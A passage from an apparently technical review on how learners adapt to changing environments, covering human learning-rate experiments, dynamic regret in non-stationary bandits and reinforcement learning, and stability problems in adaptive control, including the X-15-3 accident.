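Pulcu and Browning got a different result when they had seventy people choose between two shapes, each of which brought a varying share of a possible win and a possible loss. They varied volatility and noise separately from block to block. Learning rates rose with volatility, but noise had no overall effect on them. In the blocks with low volatility, people learned faster when there was more noise, although they should have learned more slowly.

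Pulcu and Browning then tried to reproduce this with an ideal Bayesian learner impaired in different ways. When they removed its ability to follow changes in noise, its responses to noise were much less accurate than people's. Removing its ability to follow changes in volatility made it misjudge volatility, which people did not. The learner that best matched people estimated both quantities, but only roughly, in the extreme case as just "high" or "low". They conclude that people do respond to noise, but with estimates so imprecise that they mistake some noise for volatility.

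Foucault, Weber and Hunt (2025), in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, suggest that people adjust their learning rates to the way the environment changes. They ran two experiments with 30 people each, in which participants predicted the direction of a beam. The average direction jumped occasionally in one experiment and drifted constantly in the other. With jumps, people's learning rates rose steeply with the size of the error. With drift, large and moderate errors led to similar rates. A model based on jumps fit every participant in the jump experiment better than a model based on drift, but it fit only 10% of participants better in the drift experiment.

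This matters for noise because a learner that expects jumps reacts strongly to large errors, and noise produces more of them. Its average learning rate can therefore rise with noise, even if it correctly responds less to an error of any given size when there is more noise. Foucault and colleagues point out that Piray and Daw told their participants that the bird moved a little on every trial, whereas Pulcu and Browning did not explain how their outcomes changed. Pulcu and Browning's participants may have been looking for jumps. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Foucault and colleagues told all their own participants what kind of change to expect. Their study is a preprint that they have not yet revised in response to reviewers.

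People may also be unable to report what they are responding to. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) found higher learning rates under volatility and, within the volatile blocks, lower rates under noise. Yet when the researchers asked participants after each block how volatile and how noisy it had been, their answers did not reflect the differences.

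### Evidence from animals, and results that do not fit

The evidence from animals is less direct. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* reports on rats that chose between options in 2,630 blocks of trials. Their fitted learning rates were higher in the first ten trials of a block than in the last ten, as they should be when conditions have just changed. Behrens and colleagues cite an experiment in which macaques with damage to part of the anterior cingulate cortex based each choice only on the latest outcome. This is equivalent to a learning rate of 1 and suggests that the region helps preserve the influence of older evidence.

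*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) calls the experimental evidence on volatility mixed, because some studies have found lower learning rates in more volatile environments. In its own experiments, conditions changed only after thousands of trials, and fixed learning rates described the animals' choices well. This result does not contradict the theory, which gives little reason for learning rates to vary when conditions change so rarely.

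*Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (2025) tested adolescents and adults in two environments, designed so that an ideal learner would use a higher learning rate in the volatile one. Both groups used a lower rate there. They adapted by choosing more randomly, which helped them collect more rewards. A person who often tries other options will notice when one of them has improved, even with a low learning rate, so adjusting the rate is only one way of coping with volatility.

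### Whether simpler rules would do

A good match between people and an ideal Bayesian learner does not show that the brain performs the same calculation. If q and r are constant, for example, a full Kalman filter eventually behaves exactly like a delta rule with a fixed learning rate, so no experiment could tell the two apart after the early trials. Distinguishing them requires a task in which the best learning rate varies.

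Even in those tasks, the models often make similar predictions. In Behrens and colleagues' first experiment, the Bayesian learner predicted 87% of choices, a delta rule with a single rate per person predicted 85%, and one with separate rates for the two phases predicted 86%. The gap was larger on difficult trials, where the two options were worth nearly the same, at 76%, 69% and 73% respectively. Behrens and colleagues also point out that the Bayesian learner had no learning parameters to fit to the data, while the delta rules had 18 and 36. This is reasonable evidence that learning rates vary, but weaker evidence about how the brain sets them. A second Bayesian learner, which assumed jumps instead of drift, made different predictions from the first on only 9 of 580 trials.

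Several methods come close to the Bayesian solution with less computation. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) combines a few delta rules with different learning rates. Rules with high rates are more accurate just after a jump, and those with low rates are more accurate after a long quiet period, so shifting the weight between them has much the same effect as adjusting a single rate. Wilson and colleagues reported that a small number of rules was enough to match human performance, but in a 2018 correction they disclosed an error that changed some of the results, so the exact number is less certain than the general idea. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) uses two delta-type rules, one to learn the quantity and the other to learn its volatility from the size of recent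 errors.

*Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* (2026) criticizes nearly all of these models, including Kalman filters and change-point models, for assuming that learning speeds up with uncertainty or with signs of change. A researcher who fits only such models can't discover that some people learn differently.

Finally, an apparent change in the learning rate may be a change in how people decide. To infer a learning rate from choices, researchers have to assume how people combine the probability of a reward with its size. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* reviews evidence that people and monkeys often add the two instead of multiplying them, and that the relative weight of each depends on volatility. If a model leaves this out, the fitted learning rate may partly reflect how people combine probability and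 size. This concern applies to Behrens and colleagues' rectangle task, although their model allowed for people over- or underweighting probability. It applies much less to the bucket task, in which participants showed their estimate directly by where they put the bucket.

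## Measuring a learner against a best choice that moves

A learner's estimate can be wrong without making its choices worse. If the courier thinks the good route is punctual with probability 0.6 when the true figure is 0.8, the courier will still choose it over a route with a probability of 0.3. Researchers therefore often judge a learner by its regret, which is the total reward it loses over time compared with some better way of choosing. When the environment changes, the regret depends heavily on which comparison they use.

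### Static and dynamic regret

Let f(i,t) be the average reward of option i at step t, and let c(t) be the option that the learner chooses. Over T steps,

static regret = max over i of { Σ f(i,t) } − Σ f(c(t),t)

dynamic regret = Σ { max over i of f(i,t) − f(c(t),t) }

Static regret compares the learner with the best single option for the whole period, while dynamic regret compares it with the best option at each step. In a Markov decision process, each option is a whole policy. If the environment is stationary, the same option is best throughout, so the two measures are equal.

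Suppose the courier works for 10,000 days and the routes swap once, halfway through. A courier who always takes route A can expect 0.8 × 5,000 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 5,500 parcels to arrive on time. Always taking route B also gives 5,500, so no fixed choice does better, and the courier who never adapts has a static regret of zero. Taking the better route every day would give 8,000. The dynamic regret is therefore 2,500, the number of extra parcels that arrive late because the courier doesn't adapt. A courier who switches 100 days after the swap has a dynamic regret of 50.

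Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, call dynamic regret much more meaningful than static regret for changing environments. It is also a harsh standard, because the imaginary competitor switches choices the day the environment changes, while every real learner needs time to notice. The useful question is therefore how small dynamic regret can be.

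### The best achievable rates

The answer depends on how much the environment changes, which Wei and Luo measure in two ways. L is the number of stationary segments, or one more than the number of changes. Δ, the total variation, adds up the size of the changes:

Δ = Σ max over i of |f(i,t) − f(i,t+1)|

One swap of the courier's routes gives L = 2 and Δ = 0.5. If the two probabilities instead change a little every day for 10,000 days until they have swapped, Δ is still 0.5 but L is 10,000.

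A rough calculation gives the learner's worst-case loss under each measure. Telling apart two options whose average rewards differ by g takes about 1/g² observations. Each wrong choice loses g, so the learner loses about 1/g while finding out which option is better. This loss grows as g shrinks, until g is about 1/√n and n steps are too few to detect the difference. The worst-case loss over n steps in a fixed environment is therefore about √n. With L segments of T/L steps each, the learner loses about √(T/L) per segment, for a total of L × √(T/L) = √(LT).

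When the best choice drifts, a learner can start afresh every n steps. It then loses about √n to learning in each of T/n blocks, or T/√n in total. Within each block it also relies on slightly outdated results, and over all the blocks it loses at most about nΔ this way. Longer blocks reduce the first loss and raise the second. The two are equal when n = (T/Δ)^(2/3), and each is then Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). For the gradual crossover, this means starting afresh about every 740 days.

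Wei and Luo describe √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T as the best possible rates, even for a learner that knows L and Δ in advance. The learner can aim for whichever is smaller. For 10,000 days, the formulas give:

| Environment | L | Δ | √(LT) | Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One swap | 2 | 0.5 | 141 | 468 |
| A swap every 100 days | 100 | 49.5 | 1,000 | 1,804 |
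| Gradual crossover | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 468 |

The formulas describe only how regret grows in the worst case, and they leave out constant factors and powers of log T, which can be enormous, so these numbers don't predict how many parcels will be late. L and Δ also count changes that don't affect which choice is best. If route A's probability moves between 0.8 and 0.7 every month while route B's stays at 0.3, both measures keep growing, but a courier who stays on route A has no regret.

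### Change that never slows

If the environment keeps changing at the same pace, even the best achievable regret is proportional to T. Suppose a probability moves up or down by 0.001 every day. Then Δ = 0.001T, and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) becomes 0.1T. Change points at a constant hazard rate have the same effect. With a 1% chance of a swap each day, L is about 0.01T, and √(LT) is again about 0.1T.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) conclude in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that regret can grow more slowly than T under continuous drift only if the drift fades fast enough. When the environment changes abruptly instead, the same result requires the gaps between change points to lengthen as T grows. Many theorems about "sublinear regret" therefore concern environments that gradually settle down.

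A learner can be useful even if its regret grows linearly, since even the best learning rate for tracking a drifting quantity leaves an error that never disappears. The important measure in such an environment is the loss per step. If the routes swap every 100 days and the courier notices after 10, the courier loses 0.05 parcels a day on average, compared with 0.25 for a courier who never adapts.

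### Forgetting at a fixed pace

The simplest methods forget old results at a rate the designer sets in advance. Discounting multiplies the weight of every old result by a constant below 1 at each step, much like a constant learning rate. A sliding window gives equal weight to the latest W results and ignores the rest. Scheduled restarts erase all past results every n steps.

All three can lose a lot if the designer chooses the wrong pace, and the right pace depends on L or Δ, which designers rarely know. Even when they know L, Wei and Luo point out that a fixed discount, window or restart period achieves L^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best. For one swap in 10,000 days, that is 585, compared with 141 for √(LT). The reason is easiest to see for restarts. Long blocks leave the learner with outdated knowledge for a long time after a change, but shortening them makes it relearn the same facts repeatedly while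 nothing is changing.

RestartQ-UCB, a version of Q-learning by Mao and colleagues, restarts on a schedule. It begins by setting every entry in its table to the highest total reward possible from that point. The learner always takes the action with the highest entry, and experience gradually lowers the entries that are too high, so it tries all the promising actions. At the end of each period, it raises every entry to the maximum again.

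Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found this design wasteful because a restart discards everything learned, including what is still true, and happens on schedule even if the current policy is working well. Their partial restart raises each entry only by the most that its true value could have changed, which requires an upper limit on the amount of change. Their adaptive restart happens only if restarting seems likely to earn more than carrying on. Suppose the learner now earns 30 per period, has earned 80 at its best, and earned 20 while it was first learning. With ten periods left, carrying on should yield 300 and restarting should yield 20 + 9 × 80 = 740, so the learner restarts. With one period left, carrying on should yield 30 and restarting 20, so it carries on.

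In small simulations, these changes reduced dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated environments and by 91% in one designed to be hard to explore. The adaptive rule considers only the rewards that the learner is collecting, so it can miss improvements in options the learner isn't using. If the courier's usual route stays at 0.8 while the neglected one improves from 0.3 to 0.95, the collected rewards give no reason to restart.

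Erasing everything may still be reasonable, because repairing old knowledge also takes computation. By the Bellman equation, the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, so changing a single reward may alter the values of many states. Gerogiannis and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Peng and Papadimitriou that the worst-case computational complexity of restarting is often comparable to or better than that of continual adaptation. But a courier who starts again may save a lot of computation and still deliver many parcels late while relearning the roads.

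### MASTER

A learner that could detect changes would not need a schedule, because it could keep learning while the environment was stable and restart only after a change. Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, does this for almost any reinforcement learning algorithm (the "base algorithm") that works in a stationary environment. They claimed that it achieves the smaller of the two best rates without knowing L or Δ, in settings ranging from bandits to Markov decision processes with separate episodes.

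MASTER requires the base algorithm to produce an optimistic forecast at each step. While the environment is stable, this forecast is very likely to be at least as high as the best achievable average reward, and the rewards fall short of it by only a limited amount. MASTER restarts if either of two things happens:

- Rewards fall too far below the forecasts. This would happen if the courier's usual route became worse.
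- Rewards rise too far above the lowest forecast so far. This would happen if a neglected route became much better and the courier tried it again.

An experienced learner may hardly ever retry a neglected option, so MASTER also starts new copies of the base algorithm at random times. In a block of 16 steps, for example, one copy covers the whole block. MASTER also divides the block into four pieces of 4 steps and starts a new copy on each with probability 1/2, and it starts a copy on each single step with probability 1/4. It also starts copies at random on pieces of 2 and 8 steps. At any moment, the copy with the shortest assigned piece makes the decision while the others pause. Short copies can reveal large changes quickly, while long ones collect enough results to reveal small changes.

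In their 2024 critique, Gerogiannis and colleagues showed that these tests almost never work in practice. For the test that looks for low rewards, the average shortfall after t steps of a block must reach

18 (log₂T + 1) log(T/δ) ρ(t)

Here δ is a small probability of error, and ρ(t) is the average regret the base algorithm should have after t steps, where ρ(t) is at least 1/√t. With T = 10,000, the threshold is at least 23.7 even at the end of the period. Rewards and forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 1. The threshold for high rewards is three times as large.

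Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that T must be at least 1.24 billion before both thresholds can be reached. Under the same generous assumptions, the test for low rewards alone could work from about 80 million steps. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a bandit with two options, the 1.24 billion figure rises to 143 billion.

The guarantee has a similar problem. According to the critique, MASTER's bound on dynamic regret is at least

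24 (log₂T + 1) log(T) √T (1 + 15 log T)

For the courier's 10,000 days, the bound is about 44 million lost parcels, which is trivial because there are only 10,000 parcels to lose. The bound stays above T, and so remains trivial, until T is about 4 × 10¹⁴. A system that makes a thousand decisions a second would reach 1.24 billion steps in about two weeks, but it would need more than 12,000 years to reach 4 × 10¹⁴. The bound does grow as √(LT), but the factors this rate leaves out are so large that the bound has no practical use.

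The critics also ran MASTER on bandits with five options for up to 100,000 steps, averaging over 4,000 runs. In their reported results for 100,000 steps, it detected no changes. It performed about as well as an algorithm that restarted at random with 5% probability at each step. In one setting with 101 changes, an existing method that tests the rewards directly declared an average of 69 changes. A designer could lower MASTER's thresholds, but Wei and Luo's proof depends on them.

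Two years later, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) raised a more serious objection in *DARLING*, reporting an error in the proof itself. Wei and Luo schedule the copies with independent random draws. At one step they assume that an event has happened that changes the probabilities of those draws, but they still use the original probabilities. The critics believe that this error cannot be repaired and that it invalidates the bound. That leaves the claim unproven, though not necessarily false. The objection matters most for the wider range of problems that MASTER was supposed to cover, because Wei and Luo themselves credit earlier, more specialized algorithms with near-optimal regret on ordinary bandits without prior knowledge of the changes.

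### Testing the rewards directly

MASTER infers a change from the fact that the learner is doing unexpectedly well or badly. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DAL*, instead test whether the average reward of a particular option has changed. Their method, also for bandits, works as follows:

1. Try each option in a chosen set once and record the result. The set must be varied enough that any change in the environment alters the average reward of at least one member.
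2. Let an ordinary learner, designed for a stationary environment, choose for a long stretch, and then repeat the first step.
3. After each of these forced trials, test that option's record for a change.
4. If the test finds one, erase the records and restart the learner.

One of their tests, the generalized likelihood ratio test, considers every way of dividing an option's n results into an earlier part of k results and a later part. For each division it computes

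k × kl(earlier average, overall average) + (n − k) × kl(later average, overall average)

For yes-or-no outcomes, kl(x,y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)), which measures how poorly a probability of y fits results with an average of x. The test signals a change if the total reaches log(n^(3/2)/δ) for any division. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms.

Suppose that 80 of the courier's first 100 deliveries on a route are punctual, followed by 6 of the next 20. The test statistic for a change after the hundredth delivery is 9.3. With δ = 0.01, the threshold is 11.8, so the test doesn't yet detect a change. If 3 of the next 10 deliveries are punctual, the statistic rises to 12.7 and the threshold to 11.9, and the learner restarts. By then, the courier has lost about 15 punctual deliveries by staying on the wrong route for 30 days.

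DAL does not need the number, times or sizes of the changes as inputs. Its regret grows at the best rate, √(LT) apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the type of bandit, but only under the strong assumption that each change is large enough to detect and the changes are far enough apart. The guarantee also requires forced trials at a set frequency. For a courier with two routes and 10,000 days, that frequency is one round every 24,000 days, so DAL's theorem is no more useful to this courier than MASTER's.

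DAL performs better in practice than this suggests, partly because the version in most of the experiments also tests the results of the ordinary learner's own choices. It did better than every competing method in simulations of 50,000 steps and on nine datasets, including stock prices, clinical trials and clicks on news articles. Its developers ran these comparisons and did not require the changes to be as far apart as the theorem assumes.

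DAL also did well in environments that drifted slowly, even though these have no stationary segments. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the limits of this success in a follow-up, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*. They let the hidden parameters of three kinds of bandit follow a random walk and compared DAL with WeightUCB, a discounting method that was given the true amount of variation. At the slowest drift they tested, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one kind and 3.4 times in another. As the drift became faster, WeightUCB overtook DAL in two of the three kinds and came within 3–4% of DAL's regret in the third. They suggest that slow drift looks like noise over a short period, so an occasional restart is enough, whereas fast drift makes the learner's estimates outdated before the test has enough evidence of a change.

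### Detecting changes in a Markov decision process

Detection is harder when actions also affect the state, because a change may be in a part of the environment that the learner seldom visits. DARLING, which extends the same approach to Markov decision processes divided into episodes, sets aside some episodes for probing, in which it chooses actions at random and uses the results only to look for changes. It keeps a separate record of the rewards for each combination of state, action and step within the episode. To detect changes in the transitions, it also records whether each possible next state followed. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, it keeps 100 records of rewards and 1,000 of transitions. It restarts when it detects a change in any of them.

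In the same paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove what they believe is the first lower bound for this kind of problem. For any algorithm, there is some environment with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N changes in which its dynamic regret over T episodes is at least of the order of

√(S A H³ N T)

DARLING matches this rate up to logarithmic factors if the changes are far enough apart and random actions have at least some minimum probability of reaching every state at every step. If only one sequence of ten choices between two actions leads to a certain state, a probing episode reaches it with probability 1/1,024, so a change there could go unnoticed for a very long time.

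DARLING earned more reward than its competitors in all ten simulated environments, including in tests with gradual drift. Some tests had more than 600 changes in 50,000 episodes. As with DAL, the results are good evidence that the method works on these benchmarks, but the theorem can't explain them because almost all the tests violated its assumptions.

### Changes that are too small or too close together

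Missing one change can also make later ones harder to detect, a problem that is hidden by assuming changes are far apart. Suppose a route's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the learner misses the change. After 100 days at each level, the learner's average is 0.55. If the true probability then moves to 0.55, a test that compares new results with this average will not detect the change. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) calls this endogenous confounding, because the learner's failure to discard old results distorts its later tests.

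A learner can do well without detecting every change. For example, a learner might predict the average of a noisy quantity that jumps S times in T steps, with its regret measured as the sum of its squared errors. Detecting a jump of size d takes about σ² log(T)/d² observations, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Until then, each prediction adds about d² to the regret, so the jump adds about σ² log T in total, whatever its size. A small jump takes longer to detect but adds less regret per step, and a jump that reverses before the learner can detect it adds even less in total.

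Their algorithm restarts only when the evidence for a jump is strong compared with the uncertainty of its current average. They prove that its regret is at most of the order of σ²(S + 1) log T. The proof assumes that the average stays within some finite range, but the jumps can be arbitrarily small and close together. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. So far this result covers only prediction, where the learner sees every new value whatever it predicts. The courier learns only about the route taken that day and would have to accept some late parcels to find out whether the other route had changed.

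## Adaptive control and the conditions for its stability

A learner with poor estimates usually just collects less reward. Poor adjustments in a control loop can do more harm by making the system unstable, because each one changes how the plant behaves and the controller then adapts to that behaviour. Control engineers therefore put stability before performance.

Control theorists usually work in continuous time, where x' is the rate at which x changes, not its next value. In their equations, u is the input the controller applies to the plant, and a is often a property of the plant, not an action.

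### The MIT rule

According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, Whitaker and colleagues added an outer loop to an ordinary feedback controller in 1958. It adjusts a controller parameter θ by what became known as the MIT rule:

θ' = −g e (∂e/∂θ)

Here e is the plant's output minus the desired output, and ∂e/∂θ is how much e would change if θ were slightly higher. The adaptation gain g controls how fast θ changes, like a learning rate. The rule always moves θ in the direction that should reduce the squared error, but the plant takes time to respond, and a long enough lag between an error and its correction can make the loop unstable.

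Suppose the controller multiplies a constant command r by θ, and the output follows

y'' + y' + y = θr

The output should settle at r, so the correct θ is 1. With e = y − r, the sensitivity ∂e/∂θ settles at r as well, and the rule becomes θ' = −g r e. Differentiating the plant's equation and substituting this gives

e''' + e'' + e' + g r² e = 0

The error dies out only if g r² is below 1. With g = 0.5, the loop is stable when the command r is 1 but unstable when r is 2. At r = 2, the output swings ever more widely around its target because θ keeps changing while the plant is still responding to earlier changes. Tests that used only small commands would miss this instability.

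### Following a reference model

Engineers responded by looking for update laws that came with a proof of stability. The best-known result is model-reference adaptive control. The designer specifies a reference model, which is a stable simulated system that behaves as the plant should. The controller then adjusts itself until the plant behaves like the model.

Take a plant x' = ax + u, where a is unknown, and a reference model x_m' = −x_m + r. The controller u = −kx + r turns the plant into x' = (a − k)x + r, which is identical to the model if k = a + 1. The tracking error is e = x − x_m, and the update law is

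k' = g e x

When x is positive, k rises if x is above the model's value, because the feedback is too weak, and falls if x is below it.

This works only if some fixed gain would make the plant match the model, which is called the matching condition. With several state variables and one input, the plant is x' = Ax + bu, the model is x_m' = A_m x_m + b_m r, and the condition requires a row of gains θ\* and a number k\* such that

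A + bθ\* = A_m and bk\* = b_m

For example, a heater may warm the wall of a tank, which then warms the liquid inside. Feedback can change how the wall's temperature responds, but not how fast heat passes from the wall to the liquid. If the reference model assumes a different rate of heat transfer, no gains will satisfy the matching condition. Vernade and colleagues compare the condition to realizability, the assumption in learning theory that the best policy is among those the learner can represent.

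The designer must also know whether a positive input pushes the plant up or down, since otherwise the update law could move the gains the wrong way. If the controller can measure only the output and not the full state, the standard proofs also require the designer to know how many state variables the plant has and how directly the input acts on the output. The plant must also have "stable zeros", which means that holding its output steady never requires an ever-growing input.

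### The smallest case

The proof is short when the command r is 0 and the model rests at 0, so that e is simply x:

x' = ax + u, u = −kx, k' = g x²

It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far a system is from its goal, as energy measures how far a pendulum is from rest. If the function never increases, the system cannot run away. Here it is

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2g)

The first term measures the deviation, and the second measures how far the gain is from its ideal value. The rate of change of V is

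V' = x x' + (k − a − 1)k'/g = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x²

The unknown a cancels out. V contains a, but V is needed only for the proof, and the controller never uses a. Since V cannot increase, x and k stay bounded. V also cannot fall below 0, so the total of x² over all time is at most the starting value of V, and x must go to 0. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that the MIT rule amounts to using only the first term of such a function.

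The gain, however, need not approach a + 1. Starting from x₀ and k₀, it ends at

k = a + √((k₀ − a)² + g x₀²)

With g = 1 and k₀ = 0, a plant with a = 1 ends with a gain of about 2.0 if x starts at 0.1, but 3.2 if x starts at 2. A plant with a = 0 also ends with a gain of 2 if x starts at 2, so a cannot be inferred from the final gain alone. Once x reaches 0, the plant produces no further evidence about a, and control does not require any.

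Annaswamy and Fradkov consider this a strength of adaptive control, because a controller can guarantee safe behaviour before it has learned the plant. But the guarantee covers only where x ends up, and x may grow a lot first. If a is 5 and x starts at 0.1, x rises to about 5 before the gain is high enough to bring it down. A larger g reduces this peak but makes the loop more sensitive to lag.

The proof also assumes that a is constant. If a jumps from 1 to 3, V jumps too, and the argument starts again from the new value. Vernade and colleagues simulated such a jump in a second-order system whose damping fell to a hundredth of its earlier value. Their adaptive controller quickly changed its gains and kept tracking the reference signal. The simulation had no disturbances, and the new plant still satisfied the matching condition.

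### Estimating the plant, or not adapting at all

A self-tuning regulator estimates the plant first. Suppose the output follows

y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t) + noise

The regulator estimates a and b from past data, usually by least squares. It then chooses the input that would bring the next output to its target if the estimates were exactly right:

u(t) = (target − ây(t))/b̂

Engineers call this practice of treating estimates as the true values "certainty equivalence". Annaswamy and Fradkov summarize a classic theorem by Goodwin and colleagues for the case without noise: if the designer knows the plant's order and delay, and the plant has stable zeros, the signals stay bounded and the tracking error goes to 0. As in the smallest case, the estimates may still settle on wrong values.

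Robust control uses one fixed controller for a stated range of plants instead of learning. If the designer of x' = ax + u knows that a lies between −2 and 2, the rule u = −3x makes every deviation shrink at a rate of at least 1. This holds even if a changes constantly within that range, and there is no update law that could fail. But the gain of 3 is higher than most plants in the range need, and the loop is unstable if a reaches 4. An adaptive controller could handle that plant if the assumptions behind its proof hold.

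Engineers also combine the two in multiple-model control, where the controller runs several models of the plant at once and uses the gains that suit whichever model currently predicts best. It can then react quickly when the plant jumps between conditions the designer anticipated. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, argue from practical experience that designers should make the underlying controller robust before adding adaptation.

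### Persistent excitation

To learn the parameters of a plant, a controller needs sufficiently varied data. Consider the plant

y(t+1) = 1.2y(t) + u(t) + noise

with the fixed feedback u = −0.7y. The data then satisfy y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + noise. A plant with a = 1.9 and b = 2 would produce exactly the same data, since 1.9 − 2 × 0.7 is also 0.5, and so would infinitely many others. More observations do not help, because the input is always −0.7 times the output.

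Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Let φ be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here (y, u). It is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every direction w of length 1 and every window of T steps,

Σ (w·φ)² ≥ α

In the example, φ always lies along the line (1, −0.7), so the sum is 0 in the perpendicular direction. Varying the command would break the fixed relation between input and output and make both parameters identifiable. In the smallest case, φ is x, and the condition fails because x goes to 0.

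Good control tends to remove the variation that a controller needs to learn about the plant. If nothing ever disturbed the loop, the controller could do without this knowledge, but real plants are always subject to some disturbance. Dual control deals with whether it is worth disturbing a plant on purpose to learn about it.

### Parameter drift

Add a constant disturbance d to the smallest case:

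x' = ax + u + d

The same calculation now gives V' = −x² + dx, which is positive when x is between 0 and d. V can therefore grow when deviations are small.

For any fixed k above a, x settles at d/(k − a). This is never exactly 0, so k keeps rising. If k changes slowly, its growth rate is

k' = g d²/(k − a)²

and solving this equation gives

k ≈ a + (3g d² t)^(1/3)

With a = 1, g = 1 and d = 0.5, this produces:

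| Time | Gain k | Remaining deviation x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.6 | 0.14 |
| 10 minutes | 8.7 | 0.07 |
| 1 hour | 14.9 | 0.04 |

Judging by x alone, the controller keeps improving. On the idealized plant this could continue for ever, since any gain above a is stable. But suppose the input reaches the plant through an actuator, such as a motor or valve, that takes a few tenths of a second to respond:

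v'' + 20v' + 100v = 100u

Here v is the input the plant actually receives. With this lag, the loop is stable only for gains between 1 and 16.2. The drifting gain passes 16.2 after about 78 minutes, when x is only 0.03. The plant then starts to oscillate with growing amplitude. Since k' = g x² is never negative, the oscillation drives the gain higher, and the loop never recovers.

This happens because the controller does not match the plant. A constant disturbance requires a constant correction, but this controller can only change its gain. If its rule were u = −kx − c, with c' = g x, the extra term would adapt to cancel d, and the proof would hold again. But the designer cannot include a term for every possible disturbance.

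Rohrs and colleagues made this problem famous in the 1980s. They simulated standard adaptive controllers on a simple plant with fast dynamics that the design had neglected. The controllers had been proved stable, but the gains drifted and the loops became unstable. The "Rohrs counterexample" showed that the stability theorems, though valid, relied on unsafe assumptions. They assumed that there were no neglected dynamics or disturbances, but every physical plant has both.

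One response was to keep the signals varied. Annaswamy and Fradkov report a 1986 result by Narendra and Annaswamy that an unmodified update law stays bounded if persistent excitation is high enough compared with the disturbance. If the excitation is too low, some disturbances make the gain drift without limit.

### Bursting

Drift can also cause intermittent problems. For the earlier plant y(t+1) = 1.2y(t) + u(t), with a target of 1 and the controller u = −θ₁y + θ₂, the ideal parameters are θ₁ = 1.2 and θ₂ = 1, which bring the output to 1 in a single step. But once the output is at 1, it stays there for any pair in which θ₂ is 0.2 less than θ₁. While the output is steady, all these pairs produce the same data, and small disturbances can move the parameters from one pair to another.

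The parameter pairs differ in their effect on deviations, because each step multiplies a deviation by 1.2 − θ₁. With the ideal parameters, the multiplier is 0. If θ₁ has drifted to 2.1, the multiplier is −0.9, so deviations alternate in sign and die out slowly. At 2.3, the multiplier is −1.1 and deviations grow. The output then oscillates violently, which provides the varied data needed for the parameters to readjust. The output becomes calm again, and the parameters can start to drift again.

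Engineers call this bursting. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this explanation to a 1985 paper by Anderson, and they warn that bursting can happen in any system that tries to identify and control a plant at the same time. A long period of good performance is weak evidence that such a system is safe, because the parameters may have been drifting towards instability throughout.

### The X-15 accident

An early warning about adaptive controllers came from the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had the Honeywell MH-96 adaptive controller. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the controller monitored its output for oscillations at around 0.5 Hz, where engineers expected instability to appear. It lowered its gains when the oscillations exceeded a threshold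 and raised them otherwise. This kept the gains as high as possible, close to the edge of instability. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two fixed-gain aircraft, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

On November 15, 1967, an electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded the aircraft's controls. Its heading began to drift, and it was pointing 15 degrees to the right when it reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. It then entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was left in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

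Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, paused at about 15 degrees, went into a spinning dive and showed the same kind of oscillation. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller based on a Lyapunov proof, the aircraft recovered and completed its manoeuvre. They conclude that all the X-15 flights would have been safe with the modern controller.

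That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. They had no recorded data from the flight and reconstructed the events from radio transcripts. The 80% loss is a guess that produces a similar sequence of events, and the simulation did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. The modern controller was also designed for a loss of control effectiveness, the same failure they tested. In a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the same three engineers ask more cautiously how the interplay between aircraft and controller "might have led" to the crash.

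Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, attribute the loss of the aircraft to a combination of electrical, flight control and instrument failures. Some of these affected the pilot's decisions, and oversights in the cockpit interface design contributed. The accident is therefore good evidence that an adaptive controller can make an emergency worse, but not that adaptation alone caused the loss.

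### Remedies and their price

Engineers have developed several changes to the update law to stop drift. Their drawbacks are easy to compare in the example with a = 1, g = 1 and d = 0.5.

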